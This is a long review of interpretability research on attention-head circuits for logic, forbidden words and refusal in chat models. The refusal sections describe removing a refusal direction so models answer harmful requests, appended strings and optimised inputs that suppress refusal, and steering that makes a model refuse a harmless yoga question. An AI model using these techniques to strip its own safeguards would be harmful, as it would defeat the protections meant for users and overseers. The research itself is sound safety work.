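The team checked the locating heads by swapping the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They patched in only the keys from the swapped prompt, so that a head that locates one rule would attend to the other instead. The logit difference fell most when they patched the keys for heads 17.9, 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12. Three of these are locating heads, but 17.9 isn't in the circuit. Pairs of heads share their keys in this model, so the test can't fully separate a head's effect from its partner's.

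The circuit performs most of its computation only after the model has read the variable it is being asked about, and the team calls this lazy reasoning. When the model then writes out the rule it used, the locating and decision heads perform the same functions again.

### What the 94% covers

To test whether the 13 heads are enough, the team ran those heads normally on the original prompt and froze every other head at its value on the altered prompt. The team then divided the resulting logit difference by the full model's. They did the same in Mistral-7B with a circuit of 14 heads, and repeated both tests with one group of heads left out.

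| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

A value of −1 means that the model prefers the altered prompt's answer as strongly as it normally prefers the right one. The usual faithfulness formula gives that outcome a value of 0. On the usual scale, the two whole circuits score 0.97 and 0.99, and Gemma-2-9B's circuit still scores 0.59 without its fact-processing heads. The paper calls the effect that remains after removing any group of heads almost trivial, but that claim is too strong for the fact-processing heads.

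The fact-processing heads seem to matter less, probably because the score compares "P" with "S", which belong to different rules. Once the model has found "P or Q implies R", it can rule out "S" without checking whether P or Q is true. The 94% is therefore mainly evidence about finding the right rule.

The team tested the choice between P and Q by swapping their truth values, so that the answer changed from "P" to "Q". They patched individual heads, or parts of them, rather than isolating the whole circuit. In Mistral-7B, the highest-scoring key scored about 0.34. Heads 16.12 to 16.15 share that key, and two of them are fact-processing heads. In Gemma-2-9B, the test also picked out heads 23.13 and 27.15, which are not among the 13. The circuit is probably less complete for weighing the facts than for finding the rule.

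Since both prompts contain the same rules and facts, the frozen heads still carry correct information about everything before the question. The circuit can therefore leave out the parts that process the words "implies" and "true". The team accepts this limit and defines a reasoning circuit narrowly, as the parts that respond to the question. They add that setting the lower layers to zero or to an average could break the circuit completely. They also let one Mistral head, 14.24, run at an extra position because that improved the score, although they don't know exactly what it does there.

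MLPs may matter more than the patching scores suggest. Patching one MLP at a time mostly gave scores below 0.1, except for the first MLP, which the team thinks acts more like part of the token embedding. But these models have dozens of MLPs, and small effects can add up. In GPT-2 small, most individual MLPs also seemed unimportant until Wang and colleagues ablated all the later ones together. Every MLP ran freely in the sufficiency test, so the result shows that 13 heads can move the necessary information if the MLPs are there to process it.

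### The same reasoning in other models

Mistral-7B has the same four groups, although head 14.26 belongs to two of them. Four heads share each key and value in this model, so patching one may have little effect while the other three still carry the old information. The team added heads 9.25 and 9.26 to the circuit based on the results of patching all four together.

The analysis of Gemma-2-27B is partial because the team ran short of computing power. The model has the four groups, along with heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Several fact-processing heads affect the output directly rather than through the decision heads, so the steps run more in parallel. The team knows of no rigorous way to measure how similar circuits in different models are, and the claim that the circuits are analogous rests largely on attention patterns.

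A smaller model's circuit doesn't always have more clearly separated steps. The team trained three-layer transformers on only these problems, and they reached 100% accuracy. Their steps were less separate than those in the larger models, and the residual stream already held a partial answer after the second layer.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, criticize tests limited to one type of rule and one step of inference as narrow. They tested four newer or instruction-tuned models on 11 types of rule, with one or two steps. Information about the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. The same order appeared when they put the expression before the facts in the prompt and when they ablated only the MLPs. The MLP result is another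 reason to include MLPs in the analysis.

Chen and colleagues' results are more convincing for Qwen3 than for the other models. On problems with the facts first, Qwen3-8B was right 87% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 64% and Mistral-7B-Instruct 65%, while guessing would give 50%. The analysis included only pairs of prompts where the model got both right. Llama did this on 38% of pairs and Mistral on 35%, but random guessing would give 25%, so many of the pairs analysed for these two models may be lucky guesses.

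Attention heads may not specialise as clearly on more complex tasks either. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen models each perform several reasoning sub-tasks.

### Negation, syllogisms and boxes

Heads also matter for simpler logic. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 sentence pairs that differ only in a negation, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They traced GPT-2 small's response to negation to a few heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6. Ablating random heads had almost no effect.

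The role of these heads is less clear. Ablating them raised the negation score on the team's own sentences but slightly lowered it on an outside set of 360 pairs. The score is also hard to interpret. It is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text. If the word fits the affirmative sentence, a model that understands negation should give a positive value, but the paper counts negative values as success. The experiment shows that the heads affect how the word's probability differs between the two texts, but not that they compute negation correctly.

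*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studied prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" in GPT-2 medium. Early heads push the model towards "B" because they repeat the first premise. Head 11.10 then lowers the logit of "B", the term that both premises share, and later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt. With letters as terms, ablating the circuit destroyed the model's performance, and the circuit alone fully restored it.

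The same heads were not enough when the premises contradicted common knowledge, as in "All people are blond". Changing the subject of a syllogism makes no logical difference, but it lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.66 with words, compared with 0.00 with letters. Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads bring in world knowledge and interfere with the reasoning. Refusal circuits may face the same problem, because judging whether a request is harmful depends heavily on world knowledge.

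They also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without extra assumptions. It was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored at least 60%. It also passed both tests on a fifth form, where the model scored 43% and on average did not prefer the right word. Sufficiency therefore shows that a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, even when the model is wrong.

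*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest circuit in this group. Its prompts list seven boxes with an object in each and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". Path patching in Llama-7B found 90 heads, and removing those that contributed less than 1% left 72. The circuit mainly passes along the position of the right box in the list, and the last heads use that position to find and copy the object.

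Prakash and colleagues tested these 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They set all other heads to their average outputs and left all MLPs running. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Further training | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
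| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with few added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Guessing among the boxes would score 0.14, and random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. The circuit clearly survives fine-tuning, but the arithmetic models also use other heads. A new search in each of these models found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original circuit.

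Vicuna-7B is the most relevant version for refusal because its training turned a base model, Llama-7B, into a chat model. That training left the circuit nearly unchanged, but Llama-7B could already track objects. Refusal is largely learned during this later training, so the result doesn't show whether a new behaviour would also be carried out by a few heads.

### Model size and attention design

Larger models don't necessarily need larger circuits. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) claims that the design of the attention heads predicts a circuit's compactness better than the number of parameters does. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them to save memory. Venkatesh compared Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table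 shows how many heads Venkatesh had to ablate, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of the performance.

| Model | Attention | Choosing a name | Repeating a sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | Fails the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
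| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the two families is large, but it doesn't show that attention design is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models could settle the question. He also used different prompt formats for facts in the two families. For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, the paper reports eight ablations in the text but one in the table.

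A more basic problem is that the measure finds bottlenecks, and finding one doesn't explain how the model does a task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first attention layer. Choosing a name and recalling a capital city have little in common, so heads there may do general work that the model needs for almost any text. As a control, Venkatesh ablated random heads in the middle layers, which did no damage. To rule out a general bottleneck, he would have to ablate the first-layer heads and test the model on unrelated tasks.

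The other circuits fit his claim loosely. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B share keys and values between heads and have circuits of 13 and 14 heads, while the original Llama-7B uses standard attention and has a circuit of 72. But the tasks and the rules for including a head also differed. Training can change a circuit's size too, so architecture can't be the only factor. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that a Stanford project trained from scratch. On a name task, two heads were enough to transfer the answer in each of the five models, but OpenAI's model needed three. By this measure the GPT-2 name circuit has three heads rather than 26, so a circuit's size also depends on what researchers require the circuit to do.

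The evidence on size alone is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that the heads' contributions became more complex in larger GPT-2 models, and Gemma-2-27B has more kinds of heads than the 9B version. In Pythia, however, the name-choosing task required fewer ablations in the 6.9-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one.

### Why these tasks suit attention heads

In the logic problems, the prompt contains both the answer and everything needed to determine it. The model has to combine a rule and a fact at the last position, and only attention heads can move information between positions, so any solution must use them. The MLPs can change the information that arrives, but the final step is little more than copying "P". Simpler truth-value prompts, such as those Saraipour and Zhang (2025) used with GPT-2 small in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, have the same form. In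 these prompts, one statement is true, a second matches it, and the model has to complete the sentence about the second.

The prompts also work well for experiments. Changing R to T in the question alters one token and keeps the length, the facts and the rest of the wording the same. Both versions have a known right answer. Any head whose output changes must be responding to the question. Because the first token shows which fact the model has chosen, a single logit difference can measure the result of several steps.

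In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a task that lacks some of these advantages. Their prompts about boxes were like those of Prakash and colleagues, but added instructions to put objects in or take them out. For "put", they used path patching in CodeLlama-13B and found four groups of heads with the same roles as before, although many of the heads were different. For "remove", their attempts to find a circuit failed.

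One reason is that success at "remove" means *not* naming an object, and activation patching is poor at tracing a signal that should be absent. Another is that many counterfactuals make no sense, since nobody can remove an object that isn't there. Tang and colleagues instead used classifiers trained on the model's activations and found a tag on the removed object. The tag makes the model less likely to name that object for any box, not only the one it came from. They correctly predicted that this would cause mistakes. In 84% of cases where the prompt told CodeLlama-13B to remove a hat from a box that didn't contain it, the model failed to list the hat in the box that did.

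Refusal lacks most of the advantages of the logic problems. "How do I break into a house?" contains no statement that the request is harmful, so the model can't copy that judgment from the prompt and has to rely on what it learned in training. Replacing "break" with "move" changes the topic as well as the harm, so the counterfactual is less exact. A refusal can also begin with "Sorry", "I" or "As", so no single pair of tokens captures the decision as cleanly as "P" and "S" do in the logic problems.

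## Small sets of heads in Llama-2 chat models: forbidden words and refusal

Some of these difficulties disappear when a model only has to avoid saying one known word. Tony Wang, Miles Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2, a family of chat models from Meta, to complete a factual statement without using a certain word, which was sometimes the right answer. Also in December 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Balcells Obeso looked for the heads responsible for refusal in the smallest Llama-2 chat model. Both teams found a small set of components that could produce the behaviour, and other researchers have since studied both questions in newer models.

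### Thirty-five components that hold back a word

One of the statements was "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". *Forbidden Facts* compared prompts that forbid the right answer, here "California", with prompts that forbid a wrong one. It measured the effect in odds, the probability of the right answer divided by the probability of anything else. Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average, which is enough to reduce a probability of 90% to less than 1%.

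At the last token position, the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model is the sum of 1,057 vectors: the token's starting vector, the outputs of 1,024 heads and the outputs of 32 MLPs. *Forbidden Facts* used a form of path patching that measures only each component's direct effect on the output, and ranked the components by how much they suppressed the right answer. The paper found that 35 of them (28 heads and 7 MLPs) were enough to reproduce the whole effect, while an abstract on the conference website gives 41. The small difference may be because the team reran the experiments after discovering, late in the project, that their software had loaded Llama-2 incorrectly. The rerun gave essentially the same results.

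The 35 components cover only the last step. A head that lowers the logit of "California" needs earlier components to supply information about which word the prompt forbids. The GPT-2 name circuit study traced such earlier steps back towards the input, but *Forbidden Facts* stopped before that point. A full circuit would probably be larger.

The 28 heads also work differently from one another, both in which tokens they attend to and in what they write as a result. If all 35 components contributed equally to a thousandfold drop in the odds of the forbidden word, each would lower the odds by only about 18%. Even the strongest heads did not reliably suppress the forbidden word on their own. Some lowered the logit of whatever they attended to, and the team could make them attend to the wrong word. In one prompt that allowed the answer "California", the team added "from California" to the description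 of the assistant, and the model switched from the correct answer to "Bay". Other components made the forbidden word more likely. The team did not try to explain the seven MLPs because there was little earlier work to build on.

The team counted 34 suppressing components in the 70-billion-parameter model, no more than in the model a tenth its size. They found no version of the "California" trick that worked on the larger model, although they did not search very hard.

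The team took the trick as a sign that even this simple behaviour may have no short explanation. Arditi drew the opposite conclusion, because the team had found the trick by studying what the heads attend to and had therefore used the mechanism to predict a mistake correctly. The team replied that this depends on what counts as understanding. They could predict some mistakes, but the trick worked on some prompts and failed on others, and they doubted that a 100-page paper could hold a rule for every case. Both sides have a point, but the team made the prediction by looking inside individual heads, and the list of 35 components would not have been enough.

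Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied forbidden words in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,500 questions that call for one word. On questions where the model strongly favoured the forbidden word to begin with, Rana measured how much the last layer added to that word's logit:

| Part of the last layer | Model obeys | Model says the word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads together | −1.2 | −0.8 |
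| MLP | +9.7 | +12.4 |

The heads push against the forbidden word while the MLP pushes towards it, and most of the difference between obeying and disobeying is in the MLP, so an explanation based on heads alone would miss it. Rana also patched in values from a run without the instruction, at the position where the answer begins. Patching one layer's attention output changed the word's probability by at most 0.10, while patching the residual stream changed it by up to 0.38, so no single layer's attention output at that position carries the instruction's effect. Rana did not patch individual heads or MLPs, so the experiment cannot rule out a small group spread over several layers.

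*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found in experiments that forbidden concepts often remain recoverable from the model's internal values even when the model avoids naming them.

### Six heads that cause refusal

Arditi and Balcells Obeso (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, used requests of a single form, "Tell me how to make a", followed by an object. Sixteen requests named a harmful object, such as a bomb, and sixteen named a harmless one, such as a pie. Only the object changes, so the two sets have the same tone and nearly the same length. To measure refusal, the researchers took two logits at the last token position, before the model writes anything:

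refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

The score was high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones, with a clean gap between them.

They then patched the residual stream from harmful requests into harmless ones, one layer and one position at a time. As expected, the score rose when they patched the object's position in an early layer, which in effect replaces "pie" with "bomb", and when they patched the last position in a late layer, which overwrites the output directly. But it also rose when they patched layers 5 to 15 at the first token of the marker that closes the user's message. That token has nothing to do with pies or bombs, but it comes after the request, so heads can gather information about the request there. When they patched this position in layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie, though its reply was still about pies. Arditi and Balcells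 Obeso suggest that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately, and that the patch changed only the harmfulness.

Most of the effect at this position came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. The researchers patched only the six heads there with a patching score above 0.005, a threshold they chose. The model then said it was happy to help with the pie, but warned that it could not give a recipe with harmful or illegal ingredients. When they doubled the six heads' outputs, the reply began "I cannot fulfill your request", although it went on to offer general tips about pies. With doubled outputs, the model also refused to explain how to make a quilt, a website or a teddy bear, and it described the teddy bear as a living being.

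At their normal strength, the six heads produced a caveat rather than a clear refusal. The researchers do not report the same test with six random heads, which would show how unusual these six are. Arditi later said that inducing refusal is generally quite easy, and gave the six heads as an example. If so, many other sets of components might pass the same test.

The replies also show a weakness of the refusal score. "I'm happy to help" and "I cannot fulfill your request" both begin with "I", so the first token does not distinguish helping from refusing. The score compares two other tokens, and the model used neither. The score worked well for sorting the 32 requests and finding candidate heads, but the researchers still had to read the replies to see whether the model refused.

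All of these experiments used one prompt template and one kind of harm, dangerous objects. In preliminary tests with other templates, Arditi and Balcells Obeso got similar results and found four heads that appeared every time. At least two of the original six heads therefore seem to depend on the template's wording.

The results were weaker in Google's Gemma 2 models. *A replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, an informal write-up, found 11 heads above the same threshold. The signal from the heads induced refusal in the 9-billion-parameter model only when multiplied by more than 26, and it did not induce refusal at all in the 2-billion-parameter model. The author also considers the "Sorry" and "Sure" score "quite lossy".

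### Sufficient but not necessary

A reader asked in the comments whether turning down the six heads would make the model answer requests it normally refuses. Arditi replied that they had tried replacing the heads' outputs with their values on a harmless request, and had also tried ablating the heads, but the model still refused strongly in both cases. Arditi concluded that the six heads are sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must also trigger it.

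An OR arrangement would produce both results. Suppose pathway A consists of the six heads and pathway B consists of some other components. A harmful request activates both pathways, a harmless request activates neither, and the model refuses if at least one is active.

| Request | Experiment | Pathway A | Pathway B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | Off | Off | Answers |
| Harmless | Patch A in | On | Off | Refuses |
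| Harmful | None | On | On | Refuses |
| Harmful | Remove A | Off | On | Refuses |
| Harmful | Remove A and B | Off | Off | Answers |

Only removing both pathways stops the refusal, and researchers cannot run that experiment until they have found B.

In principle, patching harmful values into a harmless run should reveal pathway B as well as A. But Arditi and Balcells Obeso picked their six heads from a few layers at a single position, so they could have missed B. It could run through another position, for example if a later head reads "bomb" directly from the request. It could also depend on several components together, so that patching any one of them alone would have no effect.

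A faithfulness score would not reveal the missing pathway either, so finding it would require a completeness test. A and B each get a perfect faithfulness score of 1 on their own, so two teams could report perfectly faithful refusal circuits with no heads in common.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found this problem in GPT-2 small, on the name-choosing task and two others. Most search methods look for components whose removal changes the output, and they favour small circuits. When either of two connections is enough on its own, such a search can drop one without making the circuit less faithful. An estimate based on gradients may miss both, because removing either one alone has almost no effect. The paper therefore combined removal with patching in the opposite direction. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as the usual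 ones of the same size, but removing them from the model did more damage, and they varied less between runs of the search. In the name-choosing circuit, interchangeable connections nearly always came from heads with the same function.

The six heads could also look sufficient but not necessary without a second pathway, if their contribution is one part of a larger sum. Suppose the model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0. A harmless request scores −3, a harmful one scores 8, and the six heads account for 4 of the 11 points of difference between the two requests. Patching the heads into the harmless request raises its score to 1, so the model refuses. Removing them from the harmful request lowers its score to 4, so the model still refuses.

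The two explanations predict different scores. If B can produce the refusal alone, removing A should leave the refusal score unchanged, but if their effects add, the score should fall by 4. Arditi reported only that the model still refused, not how far the score fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such yes-or-no measures, because a component can matter a lot without pushing the model across the threshold. The mild reply at normal strength fits a sum somewhat better, since a complete second switch should have produced a full refusal without doubling. A mixture is also possible.

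For each of the six heads, Arditi and Balcells Obeso took the difference between its average outputs on harmful and harmless requests. The six differences were similar vectors, so the researchers averaged them into one. Adding this vector to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it could suppress refusal of harmful ones, even though removing the heads could not. This could be because other components write a similar vector, which subtraction would cancel whatever its source. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) later reported a direction of this kind in each of 13 chat models.

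## Refusal as a direction that many components write

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in each of the 13 chat models they tested, but this result doesn't show how many components produce that direction. Later studies have found more than one direction that affects refusal.

### Finding and testing the direction

The team ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and compared the average residual stream:

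r = average stream on harmful instructions − average stream on harmless instructions

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic, and keeps what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack. The difference can be computed at any layer and token position, so the team had many candidates for each model and chose the one that controlled refusal best as the model's refusal direction.

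The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Adding r to the residual stream made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be harmful. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the team removed the direction from the stream, refusals became much rarer and a separate classifier judged many more of the replies unsafe. Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

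The evidence that refusal requires this direction is weaker for Llama 2. On another set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction led to harmful answers in 78% to 84% of cases for three Qwen models, but in only 4% to 23% for three Llama 2 models. Much of this gap comes from Llama 2's default instructions, which include explicit safety guidelines, although the team doubts that their content explains all of it. Since Llama 2 still refused most requests without the direction, it probably has another way to refuse when its instructions stress safety.

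Removing the direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the same models. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

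### The direction as a sum

The residual stream is a sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the refusal direction splits up in the same way:

r = Σ_c r_c

Here r_c is the average output of component c on harmful instructions minus its average output on harmless ones. The starting vector counts as one more term. To find how much of r a component supplies, researchers project r_c onto r, which means keeping only the part that points the same way:

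contribution of c = (r_c · r) / |r|

These contributions add up exactly to |r|, the length of the refusal direction.

Suppose that forty components contribute 0.25 each, so that r has a length of 10, and that the model refuses whenever the total is at least 5. Removing one component leaves 9.75, so the model still refuses. A researcher would have to remove 21 components to stop the refusal. But removing the direction itself cancels all forty contributions at once, and the total drops to 0. In this model, a single direction represents refusal even though the computation is spread across many components.

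Now suppose that two heads contribute 4 each and the other 38 components share the remaining 2. This model does have a small refusal circuit, because removing the two heads leaves only 2 of the original 10. But the direction is the same, and adding or removing it has the same effect, so researchers cannot use steering experiments to distinguish this model from the previous one.

After one component is removed, self-repair can change how much of the direction later components write. The decomposition also leaves out anything a component writes equally on harmful and harmless requests, because it cancels in the subtraction. A component that pushes equally towards refusal on every request would therefore get a contribution of zero.

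Arditi and colleagues applied this kind of projection to the smallest Qwen model and examined the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the direction. On harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the request itself. When the team appended a string that stops the model from refusing, the heads' attention shifted to the string, and they wrote much less of the refusal direction. This links particular heads to the direction, but only for one model and one string, and a ranking doesn't show whether the top eight would be enough on their own.

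### Which components are enough for steering

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for a set of components that is enough to reproduce the effect of removing the direction. They worked with whole sublayers, each either one MLP or all the attention heads in one layer. They removed the direction only from the outputs of selected sublayers, rather than from the residual stream, and dropped sublayers from the selection as long as the effect on refusal stayed nearly the same.

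| Model | Sublayers considered | Attention sublayers kept | MLPs kept | Share of the full effect | Effect of the excluded sublayers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues considered the sublayers before the point where they measured the refusal direction, counting the starting vector as one of them. Between 28% and 48% of these sublayers were enough for 88% to 101% of the full effect. They conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded" and that an identifiable mechanism assembles it.

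The mechanism looks much bigger when counted in heads. Each attention sublayer has 8 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 32 in Qwen3 4B, so the selected sets contain 40 heads and 8 MLPs in Gemma, and 128 heads and 7 MLPs in Qwen. The GPT-2 name circuit has 26 heads. Perhaps only a few heads in each sublayer matter, but an experiment on whole sublayers can't show this. The sets are also not the smallest possible. Siu and colleagues claim only that they are sufficient, and report that a core of 8 to 12 sublayers stays in the sets when the order of removal changes.

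The kept sublayers also supply only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest comes from excluded sublayers, each of which contributes little. A threshold would explain why these excluded sublayers have so little effect on refusal even though they supply up to half of the direction. In the invented model above, removing 50% to 63% of the total leaves at most 5, which is at or below the point where refusal stops. Removing the rest instead leaves at least 5, and the model goes on refusing. Changes in early sublayers also affect what later ones write, so a sublayer can have more influence than its own contribution suggests. In Qwen3 4B, two of the selected MLPs even write against the refusal direction, yet leaving either out of the set made steering less effective.

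In all four models, the largest single contributions came from attention sublayers, while the MLPs made smaller contributions spread over many layers. The MLPs generally wrote towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention sublayers wrote towards refusal on harmful prompts, but wrote little along the direction, or against it, on harmless ones. This suggests that attention carries most of the information about whether to refuse, while the MLPs add a fairly constant amount towards refusal. It also fits the earlier finding in Llama 2 that heads accounted for most of the effect at the position Arditi and Balcells Obeso studied. However, three of the four selected sets include eight or nine MLPs, so an explanation can't easily leave MLPs out.

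Siu and colleagues also claim that refusal is sparse across the coordinates of the residual stream, the individual numbers that make it up. They kept only the largest coordinates of the refusal direction, enough to cover 95% of its squared length. This took 51% to 54% of the coordinates, and steering the selected sublayers with only these retained 86% to 99% of the full effect. They take this as a sign that refusal lines up with particular coordinates.

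The numbers don't support that very strongly. If a vector's coordinates follow a normal distribution, the largest 55% or so cover 95% of its squared length, so the refusal direction is barely sparser than a random one. As a control, Siu and colleagues rotated the direction at random and found that the rotated direction hardly affected refusal. But they did not rotate the model's activations with it, so the result was just a random direction, which would be expected to steer badly even with all of its coordinates. The results do show that the small coordinates can be dropped without losing much. They also show that components do not all write to the same few coordinates, because their largest outputs fell in different places and the refusal direction emerged only in the sum.

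The side effects can also be large in these newer models. In Phi-4 Mini, removing the direction from the outputs of all the earlier sublayers lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on a knowledge test and by 28.1 points on school mathematics. Restricting the removal to the selected sublayers and coordinates kept both losses below 2 points. Part of what the full intervention removed must therefore serve purposes other than refusal.

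### Several directions and cones

More than one direction may be able to control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradients to optimise vectors for their effect on refusal, rather than comparing average activations. Adding more of a vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

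This produced directions that controlled refusal at least about as well as the difference of averages, with less damage to the model's other behaviour. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA when unchanged, 47.8 with the original direction removed and 51.4 with the optimised one removed. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. The difference of averages therefore captures something besides refusal. Arditi and colleagues had already described their method as probably not optimal.

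Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone with two dimensions contains every vector of the form

a · b₁ + c · b₂, with a and c at least 0 and not both 0

where b₁ and b₂ are at right angles to each other. All of these vectors should control refusal, including b₁ and b₂ themselves. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although sampled directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions to begin with, 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model compared with 1,536 in the smallest.

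A cone might still reflect a single mechanism, because two directions at right angles can influence each other through later layers. Here, removing one from the stream also weakened the other in later layers. The team therefore looked for directions that stay at the same strength in every layer when the other is removed, and found several in each model. Each additional one affected refusal less than the last, but still much more than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as more of these independent directions were removed together, and with four it exceeded the effect of removing the original direction. Removing several differences of averages, taken from different layers, brought no such gain.

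These results contradict the idea that refusal depends on only one direction. Removing one direction often stopped the refusal, though, so in those cases the remaining directions were not enough to produce it. The directions behave more like parts of a sum that has to reach a threshold than like separate mechanisms that can each produce refusal alone.

Some directions may work when researchers manipulate them even though the model never uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this for one independent direction by searching for input text that weakened it. With the text they found, the model stopped refusing in 36% of cases, about as often as when they removed the direction. The direction can therefore respond to ordinary input tokens, at least in unusual combinations. However, the team optimised all directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the help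 of the original direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues called their direction the refusal direction because of what it does, but noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Their comparison can't distinguish refusal from these concepts, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

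In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. They checked whether the model's activations on these prompts were closer to those on refused harmful instructions or to those on accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. The pattern appeared in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, although in Llama 2 the refusal signal emerged only in later layers.

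Taking the difference of averages at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.1, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Adding either direction to harmless instructions could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the best refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but in the other two models the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

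Since both directions can produce refusal, Zhao and colleagues needed a task where they would have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless instruction, the right answer is "No", which also expresses refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request harmful, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

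The experiment is good evidence that the directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm, because a vector that raised the judged harm a little and the score for "No" a lot would also leave the answer at "No". Training results also support a separation. When the team trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing them, but the measured harmfulness of those instructions hardly changed.

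A circuit explanation of refusal therefore has to cover at least how the model recognises harm and how that recognition leads to a refusal. A set of heads found by patching at the end of the prompt may explain only the second step.

### Refusals for other reasons

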